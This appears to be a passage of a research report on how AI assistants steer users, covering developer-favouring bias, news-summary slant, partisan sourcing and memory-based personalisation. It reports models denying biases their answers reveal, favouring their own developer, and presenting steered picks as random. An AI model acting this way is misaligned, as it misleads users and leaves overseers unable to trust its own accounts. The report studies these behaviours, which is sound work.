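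No single estimate proves bias, because a model might have reached the same estimate without it. The researchers therefore used the spread of answers to calculate how many runs must have been biased, then assumed that these were the runs with the most open reasoning. If 80 runs in 100 must have been biased, and only 30 of the runs that helped the good cause did not deny an influence, then at least 50 biased runs denied it. Even with this assumption in their favor, Claude models often denied a bias that their answers showed. The denials were not necessarily deliberate concealment, since a model may be unable to detect what influenced its answer.

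A reader of *Value leakage*, the researchers' online post about the study, objected that the models may only have been giving users the answer they seemed to want. The researchers replied that the user had asked for accuracy. They had also tried a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, but by less. So giving users the answer they seem to want probably explains part of the result, and the donation bet alone can't show how much comes from the model's values.

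### Questions about a model's developer

Tasks in which the user shows no preference between companies avoid much of that problem. In one, the user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

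The same reader reanalysed the data for Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings of the question. Gemini also gave its lowest estimate when the user mentioned Anthropic, so the gap may partly reflect something about the company. The researchers replied that this explanation fits other tasks less well. In one, the user quotes a sceptical tweet that tags one company in passing, then asks how likely large language models are to lead to human-level AI at *any* company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

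In another task, which resembles the nurse's decision, an engineer with an interesting job is offered a duller one that pays a little more and involves leading a team. The engineer asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape dull jobs, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the engineer would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic. Either list might look reasonable to the engineer, who would have to see both to notice the tilt.

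Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its replies when Anthropic had made the offer, but in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. Most other models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of theirs.

In one grading task, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers labelled with the names of different models, though one model had written them all. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, when an unbiased grader would have chosen each 25% of the time. Codex, OpenAI's agent, favoured the GPT-4o label on a different set of questions. Telling both agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed the bias. A developer could similarly hide brand names from a model while it ranks hotels, and restore them afterwards.

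Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank models. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models, which made them more likely to keep tasks on which Claude does badly. A low score is also ambiguous, because a GPT model might have a preference for OpenAI but keep it out of its answers, or it might have no such preference.

### Asking a model to choose at random

Only one of the main tasks was first tried on a GPT model, and it produced a different order. The researchers asked models to rate 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, from mountain hikes to nightclubs. In new conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree gave the model two of the activities and asked it to pick one completely at random.

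GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was 0.82, where 0 would mean no relationship. When the model had a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second, the correlation fell only to 0.53. The model could have avoided the bias by deciding in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity, but it often chose its rule after seeing the time. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the highest reasoning setting but did at lower ones.

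The models mostly presented their picks as random. They may have been steering the friends toward what seemed good for them, since the ratings closely matched the models' judgements of the users' welfare. But the friends had asked for a random choice. So an operator that wants to shuffle a list of hotels should use ordinary software, not the model.

### When a user has no preference

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can respect a user's indifference. The researchers told models to play a user with certain traits, then changed one trait, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. They compared three descriptions of the user: one that left colour out, one that stated a colour preference, and one that said the user had no consistent preference.

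An indifferent simulated user can favour one colour, as long as the split between colours stays the same when only the appetite for risk changes. The researchers counted a scenario as a failure if the probability of choosing an option moved by more than 15 percentage points. The five main models failed in at most 3.6% of 477 scenarios with a stated preference, but in 38% to 76% with stated indifference. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*.

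The gap can also distort more important decisions than the choice of a phone case. In simulated investments, the researchers told the models that brochure colours were random and that the user didn't care about colour. When the riskier fund had a vivid brochure and the safer one a muted brochure, the models chose the riskier fund for risk-seeking users more often than for cautious users, by 95 percentage points on average. With the colours swapped, the difference fell to 69.5 points. Three of the five models accounted for nearly all of this drop. Two of those three correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, so asking a model about a user's indifference is a poor test of whether the model will act on it.

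The researchers traced most of the problem to the step where the model compares the options and reads the description of the user's appetite for risk. Blocking that step reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but it also weakened the effect of risk appetite on choices about risk, which it should influence. Stating a colour preference worked because it gave the model a strong reason to choose one colour, so it doesn't help users who have no colour preference.

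A traveller might love extreme sports but not mind where their hotel is. An assistant booking for them might make the same kind of mistake and infer that they want somewhere lively. Ren and colleagues didn't test assistants advising real people, but a developer could adapt their method by changing the traveller's hobbies and checking whether the assistant picks a different hotel.

### From simulated users to real ones

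These findings are about models and apply only partly to real users. Ren and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they note that simulated choices are not evidence that real risk-seekers prefer vivid colours. Pradhan and colleagues built their messages from templates, so the replies show what real people would get if they wrote the same way, but not whether anyone would change their mind. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert arguments that rarely came up had almost no effect on opinion.

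Simulated conversations are weaker evidence, because the simulated person's behaviour affects what the assistant says next. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found the simulators too cooperative, too similar to each other and too generous in their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulators to be poor substitutes even for American users, whom the researchers expected models to imitate best. Tests with simulated users underestimated how often AI agents succeeded on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. The simulated debater who raised assistants' rate of mirroring from 50% to 79% may also be more persistent than most people.

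Researchers could test whether assistants steer real users as far as they steer simulated ones by running the same study with both. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, used a similar design. It built simulated users from real participants' profiles and had them either rank the transcripts of those people's conversations or hold their own conversations with the same models.

There is evidence that assistants follow real people's leanings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used a chatbot to discuss decisions such as how much of a dull paid task to take on. On average, 62% of the considerations the standard chatbot raised favoured what the person was already inclined to do, and the share exceeded half in 28 of the 30 decisions. Some of this may be reasonable, since people often lean toward the option with more in its favour. But someone who consults such a chatbot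 to test a first instinct will mostly hear reasons to keep it.

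## How assistants summarise news and politics

People who ask an assistant what happened in the news usually just want to be informed, and may not notice that the answer influences their opinion, while people who ask for advice know they have a decision to make. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which an average of 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that about 10% of people in another survey used chatbots for news. A summary has to omit most of its source, so critics of neutrality can argue that choosing what to omit already means taking a side.

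### One strike, two accurate summaries

Suppose a newspaper publishes this invented story:

> Rail staff will strike on Friday, stopping about 400 trains. Their union wants a 6% pay rise and has rejected the operator's offer of 3.5%. Over the past three years, pay has risen 8% and prices 13%. The operator lost €20 million last year and says a higher offer would push up fares. The last strike ended after four days with a 4% rise. One student said she would miss an exam on Friday.

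An assistant could write a summary that stresses pay:

> Rail staff, whose pay has fallen behind prices, will strike on Friday. They want a 6% rise, but the operator has offered only 3.5%. Their last strike won them 4%.

It could also write one that stresses disruption:

> A strike will stop about 400 trains on Friday, and one student expects to miss an exam. The union has rejected a 3.5% rise from an operator that lost €20 million last year.

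Both summaries are accurate, but they would probably leave readers with different views of who is to blame. The pay summary leaves out the operator's losses, and the disruption summary leaves out the rise in prices. One opens with the staff's reason for striking and the other with the cancelled trains. The word "only" adds a little more slant. The assistant had already chosen to use this newspaper rather than, say, the union's website. If it remembers that a user belongs to a union, it might give that user the pay summary and other people the disruption summary. Slant can therefore enter through the choice of sources, the selection of facts, emphasis, wording and personalisation.

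Leaving things out doesn't force an assistant to be one-sided, though. A third summary is about as short:

> Rail staff will strike on Friday, stopping about 400 trains. They want a 6% pay rise after three years in which prices rose faster than wages. The operator, which lost €20 million last year, has offered 3.5%.

This summary gives each side's main reason. It will still influence some readers, and passengers may feel that it leaves them out, so it isn't neutral in effect. But it follows a rule that an assistant could apply to any dispute between two parties.

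### Which sources an assistant uses

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how seven chatbots choose sources for questions about the US midterm elections. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the prompts involved twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer called a cited site partisan. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but 24 answers per chatbot are too few to make the exact ranking reliable.

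A publication's name often doesn't reveal who runs it. The Alaska Independent belongs to a progressive network, and a Republican-aligned group runs The Alaska Navigator. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of chatbot answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published far more during the test, so even a chatbot with no political preference would have cited them more often. The audit also doesn't show how often partisan sites turn up in answers to ordinary election questions, or whether the answers were slanted, since a partisan site can report a fact correctly. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

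One person with no access to a model can influence its answers to voters. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site that one man controls and that Werdmuller says was designed to influence chatbots. In the *Washington Post*'s tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides, but by the second round it was often linking to the Ballot Brief as well.

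Developers can probably reduce this problem. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Readers who give up chatbots won't necessarily find better sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search results did, and that AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them.

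### Selection, emphasis and wording

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet produced from 13,777 articles. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. The summaries were broadly accurate, and less politically biased and less negative than the articles.

Balance and faithfulness can conflict when an assistant summarises a one-sided article. If a columnist attacks the rail union, a mild summary gives a fairer account of the strike, which helps a reader who wants to know what happened, but it describes the column less accurately. The assistant therefore has to work out whether the user is asking about the event or the article.

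But *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark for framing in AI-written summaries, found heightened framing even on science and public health, where readers usually expect neutral language. The two results are compatible, because a summary can be less partisan than its source and still present a medical finding as a breakthrough or a threat.

Chatbots also answer political questions without an article to summarise. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models, before Sweden's September 2026 election, to write speeches, essays, social media posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and worded each request in three ways, calling the proposal a good idea, a bad idea or neither. Writing a speech and summarising news are different tasks, but both involve similar decisions about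 what to include and stress.

When the request didn't call the proposal good or bad, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of them, and DeepSeek for 38. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal, but this doesn't mean that the models were biased toward them all, since one of the supposedly neutral requests was to "write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which more or less asks for support.

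Two proposals about gender show how much the wording may have mattered. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though the two proposals would move the law in opposite political directions. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, taking the conservative side both times. It also differed from the others on migration and crime.

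Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the study, says that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. Bruinsma and colleagues found that no model was significantly closer to one party than another, but they scored balanced text as 0 and the parties' positions as 1 or 2 in either direction. A model that always wrote balanced text would therefore come out closest to whichever party held the mildest positions, even if that party was on the left or the right. The labels also need checking, because an AI model assigned them and the researchers haven't finished comparing them with human judgements.

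Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took political questions from people's old conversations with ChatGPT and put them to five newer models from other companies. Three AI judges then rated the new answers and ChatGPT's originals. In the 883 conversations that all three judges rated, between 64% and 81% of each model's answers were neutral. The rest were more often liberal than conservative, by 6 percentage points for the original answers and 24 for Mistral Large 3. Grok's gap was only 7 points, but it had more conservative answers than any other model and plenty of liberal ones, so a small average lean can hide strong leans in both directions. The judges often disagreed, so small differences between models are unreliable.

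### When the assistant remembers the reader

Most of these tests used new conversations, while real users often have a long history with an assistant. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested whether that history matters. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

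Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on. ChatGPT's answers vary even when memory is off, so the researchers used the difference in slant between two memory-off answers as a baseline. The difference between a memory-on and a memory-off answer was 0.12 standard deviations larger.

With memory on, answers shifted slightly toward the user's own party, by about 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

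The analysis is preliminary, and CITP warns that the numbers may change. The average also doesn't show whether most users got a slight tilt or a few got a strong one. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personalisation, because a model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location. The test therefore measures the effect of memory, not the full effect of personalisation.

Some of the shift may reflect the topics users care about more than their party loyalties. If a Democrat has often asked about health insurance, ChatGPT might include more about the candidates' health policies, which could make the answer look more Democratic. The user might welcome that, but two neighbours who asked the same question would still get different accounts of the race, and neither would know what the other was told.

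### Errors are a separate problem

Both of the one-sided strike summaries are accurate, while a summary with the wrong strike date would be false without helping either side. Studies of AI and news often combine the problems of one-sidedness and inaccuracy.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

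The headline overstates how often assistants misrepresent the news, because the 45% includes answers that get the news right but don't credit their source. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The figures also don't measure political slant, though the journalists did check whether answers gave context and separated opinion from fact. The assistants they tested are now more than a year old, and broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences.

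Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports an even higher figure. In its evaluation of 12,542 answers from four chatbots, 90% of answers about the midterms had at least one of three faults: they got a fact wrong, clearly leaned toward one party, or cited a news outlet that a foreign government controls. A developer can't tell from that number whether to improve the model's fact-checking, its balance or its choice of sources.

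Assistants make factual errors often enough that the errors alone matter. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

An error can also favour one side. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video that accused a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. Balance would be the wrong remedy here, because giving equal space to the accusation and the denial would still treat an invented story as an open question.

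### Whether slant changes readers' minds

A slanted answer matters more if it changes people's opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, but was not told about the instruction.

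In one task, participants asked about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve). In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants tended to move toward the model's political side, even when it wasn't their own. Democrats who used the conservative version raised the share for veterans by 5.5 percentage points on average and cut education by 5.7. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected, though those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

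The researchers had told these models to take a side, which developers of ordinary assistants usually don't do. Aldahoul and colleagues tested models with and without such instructions on 1,523 people. Participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and often discussed them with a model for three minutes before saying whether they supported them. Aldahoul's team chose models that had leaned liberal or conservative on the topic in earlier tests, and told some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

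Telling a model to argue for a side increased its influence by 10.6 percentage points. Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points). The data rule out an effect as large as the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful, but not a shift of about one point, which could matter in a close election.

This doesn't show that people can resist slanted answers, because a model that leans one way in a questionnaire may show little of that leaning in conversation. When models behaved naturally, only 50% of conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60% when the researchers told it to argue for that side.

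The choice of topics probably matters too. Most Americans have views on gun control, but few have any on the Lacey Act, a wildlife law that was one of the obscure subjects in the GPT-3.5 experiment. Even the neutral version in that experiment moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position on subjects that liberals usually support. Perhaps people learned what the policies were and liked them. Either way, even-handed information can change the opinions of people who know little about a subject, and much of the news is about things readers haven't heard of.

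Neither experiment tested news summaries, which people may read in seconds without asking a follow-up question. The slant that CITP measured was much weaker than that of an assistant told to argue for a side, and it favoured the party users already supported, so it is more likely to reinforce views than to change them. Covert arguments that seldom came up had little effect even over eight weeks, but that experiment used a single issue, and an assistant may summarise hundreds of stories a year for the same person. Researchers could test the effect of summaries more directly by randomly giving people either the pay summary or the disruption summary, then asking a week later whom they blame for the strike.

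### What each standard would ask of a summary

Defenders of neutral rules would ask for balance. Under maximum equal approval, for example, the best summary of the strike is the one that the union's supporters and its critics both find as fair as possible. The third summary would probably do better than the others. Some evidence also suggests that balance limits influence. When Aldahoul and colleagues told a model to present both sides, people who talked to it gave much the same answers as people who had no conversation. But a developer still has to decide whether passengers count as a side, and balance is the wrong goal when a user wants to know what a particular columnist thinks.

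Defenders of disclosure would ask assistants to show their sources and, for a partisan site, to name the group behind it as well as the publication. An assistant could also say when it has used its memory of the user, and mention what it left out, such as the article's coverage of the operator's losses. A full list of omissions would be as long as the article, so the assistant could mention only the few facts most likely to change a reader's view. Citations can create false confidence, however. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's finding that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were among the most likely to contain hidden errors.

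Under the endorsement standard, an assistant should select information in a way that the individual reader would approve of on reflection. A commuter may want to know which trains will run, and a union member may want the details of the offer. Both could reasonably approve of an assistant that remembers these interests, but they might be less happy to learn that it had left out the other side's best argument because of how they vote.

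Approval is easier to test for a summary than for a hotel booking, because the article still exists. An operator could show readers the full text afterwards and ask whether the summary left out anything they would have wanted to know. The pay summary might fail this test even with union members, if they wanted to know about their employer's losses before deciding how long to strike. The test is harder when an assistant combines twenty sources, since few readers would read them all, and the assistant may have missed a source that would have changed their minds.
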